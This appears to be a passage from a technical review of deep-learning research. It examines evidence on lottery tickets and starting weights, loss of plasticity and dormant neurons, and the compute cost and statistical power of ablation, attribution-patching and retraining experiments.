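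In the network that learned, the starting weights were the same for every channel, so the noise, rather than the weights, must have decided which channel took on which role. In a follow-up, *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) conclude that training doesn't require random, diverse starting weights, provided that something breaks the symmetry. The network's design also helps because, like a ResNet, it has connections that bypass each layer, which let signals through even when the layer's weights are zero.

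### Lottery tickets

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) makes the most famous claim about starting weights. It tries to explain why researchers can often *prune* (delete) 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, yet a network that has only the remaining connections from the start usually trains badly. The hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, called a *winning ticket*, that could have learned the task alone because its starting weights happen to suit the task.

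"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" found tickets by training a network, deleting the smallest weights, and resetting the others to their original starting values. It then retrained the network and repeated the process until few weights were left. To test whether the starting values mattered, it kept the same connections but drew new random values for them. The comparison is well controlled because both networks have the same structure and number of weights.

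In a small network that reads digits, the original starting weights made a clear difference. With 21% of the weights left, the network reset to its original values reached its best validation loss 2.5 times faster than the same network with newly drawn random values, and was half a percentage point more accurate. The reset network matched the full network's accuracy until only 2.9% of the weights remained, while the redrawn network began to fall behind at 21%. These results are averages over five pruned networks, each redrawn three times.

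The result is about the starting weights and the kept connections in combination. A training run from those same weights determined which connections to keep, so the two already fit each other, and redrawing the weights breaks this fit. The result doesn't show that the original weights would be good for any other set of connections.

Frankle and Carbin also found that the effect depended on the *learning rate*, the size of each training step. In two deeper networks trained at the usual rate of 0.1, resetting worked no better than redrawing. It did work better at 0.01, or when the learning rate started near zero and rose gradually to a suitable level.

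### Pruning whole channels

A lottery ticket is a set of individual weights scattered across the network, so it is weak evidence about whether a whole unit succeeds because of its starting weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing this in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, because they mostly removed whole channels (*structured pruning*). They found that training the smaller network from new random weights worked about as well as keeping its trained weights and training it a little more, and often worked better.

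Trained weights are different from starting weights, so this doesn't test the lottery ticket hypothesis directly. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared original and redrawn starting weights. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| What they removed | Learning rate | Original starting weights | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels of ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 92.72% | 92.75% |
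| Channels of ResNet-56 | 0.01 | 90.00% | 89.87% |
| 80% of ResNet-50's weights | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| 80% of ResNet-50's weights | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |

The original starting weights helped noticeably only in the last row, where the researchers removed individual weights and used a low learning rate. Even there, the winning ticket did worse than a network with redrawn starting weights and the higher learning rate. *DropNet* (2022) also found that the original starting weights didn't matter after whole neurons or channels were removed, and suggests that a learning rate of 0.1 is high enough for the network to recover from any reasonable start.

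Frankle and Carbin reply that their results agree with these up to a certain level of pruning, because a large network pruned by 80% can still have enough spare weights to learn from new starting values. They found winning tickets with up to 98.5% of the weights removed, and redrawing the starting values at that level lowered accuracy substantially. This reply is convincing for individual weights, but it doesn't explain the results for channels, where the starting values made no difference at either learning rate.

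But equal accuracy doesn't show that the units took on the same roles. Wang's two networks predicted equally well even though they divided the work among their units completely differently. For example, the dog detector might be channel 12 with one set of starting weights and channel 40 with another. Liu and colleagues' results count against the idea that channels succeed because they start with especially good weights, but they don't show whether the starting weights determine which channel does what.

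### Moving past the starting weights

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) later investigated what makes a ticket succeed or fail. They trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights but with different data orders and different random alterations to the pictures. They then compared each pair by blending the trained weights, as Kwok and colleagues did in their study of the butterfly effect. In every network except the smallest, some blends were no better than guessing, so the pair had ended in separate regions.

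For these larger networks, the starting weights alone therefore don't determine where training ends. The data order also matters, but only early in training. Two copies of a ResNet-20 made after 3% of training ended in the same region even though they then saw the data in different orders. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the copies had to be made after about 20% of training.

The same test distinguished the tickets that worked from those that failed. Tickets matched the full network only when changing the data order no longer sent them to separate regions. In ResNet-50, tickets reset to their starting weights reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for tickets with redrawn weights and about 76.1% for the full network. Resetting the weights to their values from early in training made the tickets work.

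This changes the claim considerably. Weights from early in training are no longer a lucky draw, because the network has already learned something from the data. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, asked what the network had gained by then. They took ResNet-20 after 500 steps, less than 1% of normal training, and changed the remaining weights in several ways before letting the pruned network train:

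- Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the whole benefit, so having weights of the right sizes in the right layer is not enough.
- Keeping each weight's sign but taking its size from the start of training also removed the benefit. Keeping its size but restoring its original sign preserved some of it.
- Adding random noise did little harm up to a point. The benefit disappeared once the noise was about half to one times as large as the spread of the original starting weights.

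Larger changes to the weights generally did more damage, and this explained much of the difference between the shuffles. It didn't explain the results for signs and sizes, where changes of similar magnitude had very different effects. The benefit therefore seems to depend on specific patterns across many weights, which the first few hundred steps create. Training on wrong labels didn't produce these patterns. Training on a task without class labels, such as predicting how far a picture had been rotated, came close but took much longer.

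### When shuffling changes nothing

Some methods choose which weights to delete before training. One, called SNIP, keeps the connections whose removal would change the loss most, on the theory that these are important for learning. Such methods often do better than random deletion, which seems to support the theory.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four of these methods with two controls. One kept the number of weights deleted from each layer but shuffled their positions. The other kept the positions but drew new starting values for the remaining weights. Neither control lowered accuracy for any of the methods, and shuffling sometimes improved it. The methods had found useful proportions of weights to delete from each layer, but had not identified particular weights that mattered.

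They also reversed each method's ranking, deleting the weights ranked as most important. This lowered accuracy for three of the methods but made no difference for GraSP. GraSP aims to keep weights that help training signals flow through the network, so this result is direct evidence against the theory behind the method.

Both controls did lower accuracy when researchers chose the deletions after training, and three of the four methods improved when applied partway through training. This matches the other lottery ticket results, since information about which individual weights matter seems to appear only after the network begins to learn.

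Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that neither control changed the distribution of the remaining weights much. This helps explain the null result, and it is also a reason to interpret Frankle and Carbin's original test carefully. Weights that start large may be more likely to end large and so survive pruning. If so, redrawing the surviving weights at random would change their distribution of sizes as well as their particular values. Shuffling their starting values among themselves would keep that distribution the same and help separate the two effects.

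### How far this reaches large models

The experiments that best isolate an effect of starting weights used the smallest networks. Ding and colleagues studied one arithmetic task whose possible solutions they could list in advance. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so it isn't clear what would count as a starting signal for a neuron that responds to French, for example. Wang's theorem covers the learning of a single feature, whereas neurons in a large model compete over huge numbers of features at once.

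The training method also matters. Language models are usually trained with Adam or a close relative, which adjusts each weight by a similar amount however large its gradient is. In Wang's example, this would largely cancel the advantage of a big outgoing weight and leave only the advantage of short incoming weights, so the turning speeds would differ by a factor closer to 256 than 65,000. That could still be enough to determine which neuron wins, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

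Lottery tickets have been tested in networks as large as ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. There, the original starting values were almost useless, and the useful information came from early training. Starting weights may matter even less in larger models, but a network's design may matter as well as its size. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studied networks that represent each weight as a range of probable values. In two standard image networks, versions with redrawn weights or with deletions shuffled within layers performed almost as well as the winning ticket. The gap was largest in a small *vision transformer*, which has the same basic design as a language model.

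To test this directly in a language model, researchers would first predict from the starting weights which neurons will take on some recognisable role. They would then edit the property of those weights that the prediction relied on, make equally large edits to other neurons as a control, and train with several data orders, because in a single run even a small, unrelated edit could change a neuron's role by altering the course of training.

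## Do inactive neurons make a network lose its ability to learn?

A network with fresh starting weights can usually learn any one of a series of similar tasks. If it learns them one after another without having its weights reset, it often gets worse at learning new ones. This *loss of plasticity* is different from forgetting, in which the network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, showed the effect with pairs of ImageNet classes. They trained a network to tell two classes apart, tested it on new pictures of those classes, and moved on to the next pair, keeping all the network's weights except those of the output layer. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without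 hidden neurons.

### What changes inside the network

Dead units are one suspected cause of a network losing its ability to learn. A dead unit is a ReLU neuron whose total input is negative on every example. Small changes to its weights don't alter its output, so training doesn't change them and the unit usually stays dead.

Another suspect is large weights, which can make training unstable. A third is low *effective rank*, which means that a layer's activations vary in only a few independent directions, so many neurons repeat what others already provide. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total strength that each direction contributes, then

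effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the strength and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on 800 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each task. As accuracy fell, the weights grew, the effective rank dropped and more units died, up to 25% at one learning rate. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate like this. The researchers call these changes correlates, but they also suggest that dead units are one of the causes, because methods that prevent units from dying reduce the loss of plasticity. The most successful standard method they tried, which shrinks all the weights and adds noise, also kept the weights small and halted the fall in effective rank, so its success doesn't show that dead units,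 rather than the other changes, caused the loss.

### Dormant neurons in game-playing agents

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used a looser definition of inactivity. They called a neuron *dormant* if its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer, was below a small threshold.

The share of dormant neurons rose steadily in agents learning to play Atari games. Such an agent learns partly from its own predictions, so its targets keep changing. To test whether the changing targets caused the rise, researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures. The share of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed the same, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. This is good evidence that changing targets cause dormancy, but it is not good evidence about whether dormancy reduces a network's ability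 to learn.

The evidence that dormant neurons make a network worse at learning is weaker. A trained agent with many dormant neurons was worse than a fresh network at learning to imitate a better player, but the two networks also differed in all their other weights. Deleting dormant neurons during training didn't affect the agent's scores. This confirms that the neurons were doing nothing useful, but it doesn't show that active neurons in their place would have helped.

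Another result in the paper counts against the simplest explanation, that the network runs out of working neurons. Making the layers four times as wide left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same, so the wider network had roughly four times as many active ones, but its scores improved only slightly.

### When a correlation changes direction

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured plasticity more directly. They paused training, trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps to fit randomly generated targets, and recorded the remaining error. They did this for 128 agents on simple tasks built from pictures, varying the pictures, rewards, optimizers and seeds.

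They measured how plasticity correlated with weight size, the rank of the weights, the rank of the activations and the number of inactive neurons. Each correlation was positive in one learning problem and negative in another. For example, larger weights went with more loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on handwritten digits. The researchers inferred that a quantity whose correlation reverses can't be a causal factor.

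This inference is too strong. Suppose that

loss of plasticity = weight size + 5 × share of dead units,

and that dead units also keep weights small, because they receive no training signal that would make their weights grow.

| | Weight size | Share of dead units | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, run A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Problem 1, run B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Problem 2, run A | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
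| Problem 2, run B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Larger weights go with more loss in problem 1 and less in problem 2, even though raising the weight size by 1 would raise the loss by 1 in all four runs. The correlation reverses in problem 2 because dead units are a confounder there. A quantity may also matter only in some settings; dead units, for example, might be harmless in a network with plenty of spare neurons. The reversal does refute the claim that weight size alone determines plasticity everywhere, because if it did, the correlation could never change sign.

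Something like problem 2 does occur. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) compared eight training methods on CIFAR-100, with new classes added during training. Methods that left more neurons dormant ended with *smaller* weights (a rank correlation of −0.95), because weight decay kept shrinking the weights of neurons that no longer learned.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give clearer counterexamples. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) repeatedly reshuffled the labels of a small set of digits and varied only the activation function. Networks with *leaky ReLU* neurons, which pass on a small fraction of a negative total and so can't die, still lost plasticity, so dead units aren't necessary for the loss. In another run, a penalty kept the rank of the activations high, but the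 network still lost plasticity. Large weights don't seem to be enough to cause the loss. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), a deep network without any nonlinear activation function kept learning new tasks even though its weights grew steadily.

The signs are just as unreliable in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at this, but the larger ones did so later. In the 12-million-weight model, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth rotation, but the ability to learn kept declining. In the 106-million-weight model, average weight size fell for twelve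 rotations while the ability to learn declined.

Dead units are still relevant. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy across many versions of leaky ReLU and similar functions. This correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Some networks failed for a different reason, without their units dying.

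### Several causes at once

A year after the sign-reversal result, largely the same group revised its conclusion. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, and that weight size can be a cause even though it doesn't correlate consistently with plasticity.

One mechanism starts with an abrupt change of task. The network's predictions are now confident but wrong, so the first updates are large, and they tend to push a neuron's total up or down on every input. Some neurons end up dead, while others become active on every input, which the researchers call "zombie" units. Zombie units still learn, but they pass their totals on unchanged, so they add only what a linear calculation could. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time, rather than all at once, did little harm even though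 the total number of changes was the same. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found that gradual changes reduce the problem. Abrupt changes don't fully explain plasticity loss, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also observed it in models trained on a constant mixture of languages.

Large targets can also make a network lose its ability to learn. In the 2024 study, networks trained to predict random numbers plus a constant later learned new targets more slowly, and the effect grew with the constant. This happened even though the task never changed during the initial training.

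Fixing one mechanism left the others in place. Leaky ReLU prevents neurons from dying, but networks that used it still lost plasticity. *Layer normalization*, which rescales the totals in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, kept neurons in a useful range, but performance still declined as the weights grew, and large targets still did some harm. Combining layer normalization with an *L2 penalty* on the weights nearly eliminated plasticity loss in every classification problem the researchers tried, but the L2 penalty interfered with learning in Atari agents. The combination's success supports the idea that plasticity loss has several causes, though each remedy also changes more than the mechanism it targets.

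In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tried to separate the role of dead units from that of weight size statistically. Their agents collected jewels in mazes that changed between rounds. Weight size and the number of dead units each predicted, on its own, how far rewards fell. In a regression with five measures, weight size still predicted rewards in the training mazes, but the number of dead units did not.

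Weight size might therefore be a confounder, with growing weights both causing units to die and slowing learning. But the result would look the same if dead units slowed learning by changing the weights. A regression also can't reliably separate the effects of two closely correlated predictors. In new mazes the result was the opposite, and only the number of dead units remained predictive. Juliani and Ash say their analysis doesn't establish causation.

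### What a reset changes

The most popular remedy is to reset inactive neurons. Sokar and colleagues' method, *ReDo*, regularly gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the neuron was completely dead, the reset doesn't change the network's output. Across 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates, agents trained with ReDo scored higher than those trained with weight decay or periodic resets of a whole layer.

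These resets can help, but besides reactivating a neuron, a reset discards its old weights and gives the layer a new random direction. Resetting an entire network changes even more. *AltNet* (2025) recorded smaller weights, fewer dormant units and more active features after each full reset. The benefit could come from any of these changes. Resets also aren't always needed. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), resetting a few little-used neurons at each step worked best on the ImageNet pairs, but a network with only an L2 penalty also kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

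For comparison, Sokar and colleagues reset the same number of neurons, chosen either at random or for being the most active, and performance collapsed. This shows that it matters which neurons are reset, but it is a poor control because resetting an active neuron destroys something the network uses, while resetting a dormant one destroys almost nothing.

The same problem affects *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), which studied teams of agents in a battle game. Resetting dormant neurons with ReDo gave a win rate of 50.3%, compared with 55.2% for resetting a different group that the paper calls stagnant. With the paper's own repair method, the rates were 55.4% for dormant neurons, 60.9% for stagnant ones and 46.1% for neurons that weren't stagnant. The paper concludes that stagnant neurons are the primary cause of plasticity loss, but these results show only that they are the best of these places to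 intervene. That is a weaker claim, as the fact-editing experiments showed.

Resets can also fail a manipulation check. When Robine and colleagues used ReDo on CIFAR-100, 62.3% of neurons ended up dormant, compared with 50.0% without it, and accuracy was lower. On the ImageNet pairs, ReDo removed most silent neurons, but many neurons then became active on nearly every input rather than selectively.

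### Keeping neurons active without resetting them

Robine and colleagues' own method, which doesn't reset any weights, comes closer to changing activity alone. Each neuron outputs max(0, z + β), where z is its usual total and β is an adjustable shift. After each batch, the method raises β by 0.001 if the neuron has been active too rarely and lowers it by 0.001 if too often.

Keeping every neuron active on about half of the inputs raised accuracy on the ImageNet pairs by 0.99 percentage points and helped in all ten task sequences. Looser limits on how often neurons were active helped less. This is good evidence that neurons' activity affects how well a network learns, but weaker evidence that it explains plasticity loss, because these networks already used normalization and an L2 penalty and had lost little plasticity. On CIFAR-100, where plasticity loss was greater, the method did better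 than retraining from scratch. However, the retrained networks didn't have the adjustable shift, so some of the advantage may come from a general improvement in learning rather than from preventing plasticity loss.

Preventing neurons from dying can't be the whole benefit, since the shift also improved leaky ReLU networks by 0.88 points on the ImageNet pairs. As a side effect, it made the biases in the preceding normalization layers grow. On CIFAR-100, the most tightly controlled networks had the largest weights of all the methods compared and still learned well.

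Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, changed the inputs instead. The first layers of these Atari agents kept their random starting weights, and the next layer had 64 trainable ReLU units. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the inputs to those units were far from zero and nearly the same from one screen to the next. With such inputs, a unit with random weights tends to be active on every screen or on none.

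Subtracting the average screen from each picture raised the number of live units from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63. Every agent trained with the subtraction reached a score of 18 out of 21 within 5 million steps, while none trained without it did in 50 million. But centring inputs has been standard advice for training networks for decades, and here it also changed the inputs' overall size, so something other than the extra live units may have sped up learning.

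Other results suggest that inactive units weren't the only reason. In Breakout, the subtraction raised the median number of live units from 16 to 27 without clearly improving scores. Lowering the learning rate for that layer kept even more units alive, but scores fell, perhaps because the lower rate itself slowed learning. An earlier Pong agent, trained for much longer, had scored 18.8 with only three live units.

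### A possible common cause

Dead units, large weights and low effective rank may all be symptoms of a change in the *curvature* of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks losing plasticity start each new task with fewer directions of noticeable curvature. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that this collapse in curvature comes before the failure to learn, and that remedies aimed at different suspected causes all prevent the collapse.

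*FIRE* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why the signs might appear together. For a weight matrix W, it measures

‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero when W preserves lengths and angles. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, making this number smaller limits both the sharpest curvature and the number of dormant neurons, and keeps the effective rank high. A single change in the weights could therefore produce several of the signs without any of them causing the others.

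The evidence that curvature is the cause has the same weakness as the evidence for dead units. Prakash and colleagues preserved both curvature and plasticity by penalising large weights and encouraging a high effective rank. Large weights and low effective rank are themselves among the original proposed causes, so the experiment can't show that curvature made the difference.

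## What do rigorous designs cost, and when are they worth it?

Dead units, large weights and curvature are hard to tell apart as causes of plasticity loss, partly because separating them takes more training runs, which cost money. By contrast, many of the controls missing from experiments on networks that are already trained would have cost very little.

### Testing every neuron

Cavus and colleagues searched 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Ablating each one separately on 500 prompts takes about 174 million *forward passes* (runs of the network on one input).

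A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. With 4 billion weights and 20-token prompts, the whole sweep takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need about 19 hours. The median market price to rent one is about $3.39 an hour, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a price guide from a company that rents out these chips. At that price the sweep costs about $65, or more if the model has to write long answers.

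More ambitious tests cost far more. Gemma's neurons form about 61 billion pairs, and testing every pair for redundancy on the same prompts would cost about $11 million. Larger models and longer prompts also raise the cost. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each token position separately. Ablating each of them on that prompt alone would cost about $900,000.

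### Estimating every effect at once

*Attribution patching* avoids most of this cost by estimating what activation patching would find:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × slope,

where the slope is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. A *backward pass*, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the slopes for all units at once. Each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass costs about as much as two forward ones. For 500 pairs, that is equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes instead of 174 million.

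The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line. In the earlier network that sorts cats and dogs, neuron D is max(0, 5 − C), so changing neuron C from 9 to 0 raises D from 0 to 5. But small changes to C around 9 leave D at 0, so the slope there is 0 and attribution patching gives an estimated effect of 0.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope as C changes. The slope is 0 while C falls from 9 to 5 and −1 while it falls from 5 to 0, so the average is −5/9. Multiplying that by the change in C, −9, gives the correct answer, 5. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common version that averages the slope over blends of the two inputs and needs an extra backward pass for each blend.

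Kramár and colleagues found a second way that slope-based estimates can miss important units. A neuron might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through a later neuron, for a true effect of 1. If the slope overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

These errors are often large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large. *Failure by Interference* (2025) abandoned such approximations because the resulting circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well enough.

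Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it ran from 7% to 69%, and it was above 40% for every test of factual recall. They traced most of it to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and corrected for this by adding

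½ × curvature × (change in activation)².

Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B on a task about facts. In one small model, applying it in a single large step doubled the error.

A researcher can use exact tests to check the estimates. Testing the highest-ranked units first reveals which ones matter less than estimated, but it won't find important units with low estimates. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining units, which puts an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be.

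In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact tests on a sample of neurons to correct the estimates for the others. They test 256 neurons per layer, some from across the ranking and the rest from the top, then shift every untested estimate by the median error among the neurons drawn from across the ranking. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than testing only top-ranked neurons for the same amount of time. Calculating the shift from top-ranked neurons made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, because those neurons' errors weren't typical of the rest.

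### Training a model again

Training takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The HAPAX experiment, which discouraged copying during training, used models with 1 billion weights and 41.7 billion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 41.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

Şahin and colleagues report about 576 hours per run on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At that rate, the chips ran at roughly 40% of their maximum speed, so the assumption above is realistic. On H100s, a run would take about 174 chip-hours and cost about $590.

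Two conditions with five seeds each need ten runs, or about 1,740 chip-hours and $5,900. Adding a placebo condition raises the cost to $8,800. Prices vary a lot. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid capacity from Amazon at $5.97 an hour, which would make the ten runs cost about $10,400. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price under one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The budget also has to cover designs that fail, such as the penalties and resets that Şahin and colleagues tried before HAPAX.

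Developers often train on about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with ten times as many weights costs about 100 times as much to train. One training run for a model with 100 billion weights costs about $2.8 million, and ten cost about $28 million, so most researchers can't afford this kind of experiment.

### How many seeds?

*Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power in a standard significance test at the 5% level, each condition needs about

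16 × (σ/Δ)² runs,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the size of the effect. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The true effect must be about 2.8 times that, because 1.96 is the threshold for significance and another 0.84 makes the result exceed it 80% of the time. Solving Δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7(σ/Δ)².

If σ is 0.5 percentage points, detecting an effect of 1 point takes 16 × 0.5² = 4 runs per condition, which would cost about $4,700 in total for the HAPAX models. Detecting an effect of 0.25 points takes 16 × 2² = 64 runs per condition, or about $75,000 in total.

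The formula is rough for small numbers of runs because it treats σ as known. For a 2-point effect it gives one run per condition, which is too few to measure the spread. A test that estimates σ from the same few runs needs a higher threshold, so the 1-point effect requires five or six runs per condition. Estimates of σ from five runs typically fall between 0.35 and 1.7 times the true value. Since the formula squares σ, a low estimate from a pilot study could lead researchers to plan for only an eighth of the seeds required.

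The formula also assumes that results follow a bell curve. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that a test's true error rate can differ from its stated one when the data break its assumptions. Results from training runs sometimes break them. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with unusual accuracy. More than half of the possible sets of three seeds drawn from those ten include at least one of these two runs.

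Pairing runs by seed can save a lot. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs that share a seed, the number of pairs needed is

16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)².

With ρ = 0.75, the 0.25-point effect needs 16 pairs instead of 64, lowering the cost from $75,000 to about $19,000. Pairing saves nothing when ρ = 0, and the butterfly effect can push ρ towards zero when the change comes early in training. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure how much the paired differences vary.

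By these calculations, Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity study, with 20 seeds per setting, could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.9σ. Ranadive and colleagues' study, with five, could reliably detect only effects of about 2σ or larger.

### More test questions don't replace seeds

If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, the choice of questions gives its score a standard error of 1.6 points. Using 100,000 questions reduces this to 0.16 points but doesn't change how much the score would differ with another seed.

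The margins of error in the main HAPAX results cover only variation over test examples, so they apply only to those two trained models. Cavus and colleagues used five seeds for their ablations but never retrained the model, so these seeds don't measure variation between training runs either. This is enough for a claim about one finished network, but a claim about what a training method usually produces must also account for variation between training runs.

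*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure the variation from seeds and test items together. The researcher draws a random set of seeds and a random set of test items, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over many such draws reflects both sources of variation. With only one seed, every draw contains the same model, so the method can't measure the variation between seeds.

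### Cheaper designs and their risks

The most obvious way to save compute is to use small models, and some findings carry over to larger ones. Lesci, Meister and colleagues found in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) that the pattern of memorization in a model with 410 million weights predicted the pattern in one with 12 billion. 70- and 160-million-weight models predicted it less well. The main HAPAX result also held at both 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights.

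Other patterns change with model size. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. Someone who studied only the smaller models might have concluded that longer training generally lowers accuracy. Studying a series of sizes is safer than studying a single small model, and the smaller models add little to the compute needed to train the largest. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, adding models a quarter and a sixteenth of the largest model's size raises the total compute by only 7%.

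A researcher can also save compute by branching several runs from a shared checkpoint. If the change begins 80% of the way through training, ten branches from one checkpoint take the compute of 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 full runs instead of ten. But all ten share the same first 80% of training, so they provide only one sample of that period. Five separate runs with two branches each provide five samples and take the compute of six full runs. Late branches can't test claims about early training, such as the one about class selectivity in the first epoch.

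Public collections of training runs make both approaches cheaper:

| Collection | Models | Seeds | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT, one size | 25 | 28 extra for each of five seeds |
| Pythia | Ten sizes, 14 million to 12 billion weights | 1 per size | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias, with the original Pythia runs | Five sizes, 14 to 410 million weights | 10 per size | 154 per run |

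Each MultiBERTs training run took about 1,728 hours on Google's AI chips, but anyone can now repeat an ablation in all 25 models without training them again. Checking several seeds matters because models with similar accuracy can behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with different seeds and found agreement of only about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

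These collections contain few interventions during training, so comparing their seeds mostly gives correlations. Each new PolyPythias run changed both the starting weights and the data order, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference.

### Natural experiments in the training data

Sometimes an ordinary training run already contains a useful comparison. Lesci and colleagues wanted to know how much training on a passage improves a model's prediction of that passage. A direct test would repeat the run without it. They instead used *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics, to compare passages in the training data with passages that the model never saw:

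effect = (change for trained passages) − (change for unseen passages).

Suppose the average log-probability of some passages rises from −3,000 just before the model trains on them to −2,950 afterwards. Over the same steps, the average for unseen passages rises from −3,010 to −2,990. The model improved by 20 on text it had never seen, so the effect of training on the passages is 50 − 20 = 30.

This requires two assumptions. One is *parallel trends*, meaning that if the model had not trained on the first group of passages, its performance on them would have improved as much as its performance on the second group. The other is *no anticipation*, meaning that training on a passage has no effect before that training happens. Parallel trends is plausible here because the order of the training data was random. It would be much less plausible if the developers had put the best text at the end.

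The researchers applied this to 16,300 passages and 96 checkpoints of each Pythia model. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the model with 70 million weights showed no lasting memorization. Passages seen near the end of the period studied left the strongest traces.

By the same arithmetic, running the passages through every checkpoint of the 12-billion-weight model would cost about $180, compared with about $51,000 to retrain the model. The method could also use a neuron's activation as the outcome, to test whether training on French text makes the neuron respond more to French. But it can't show what the neuron does for the network, because the data order never changes one neuron alone.

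### When a correlation is enough

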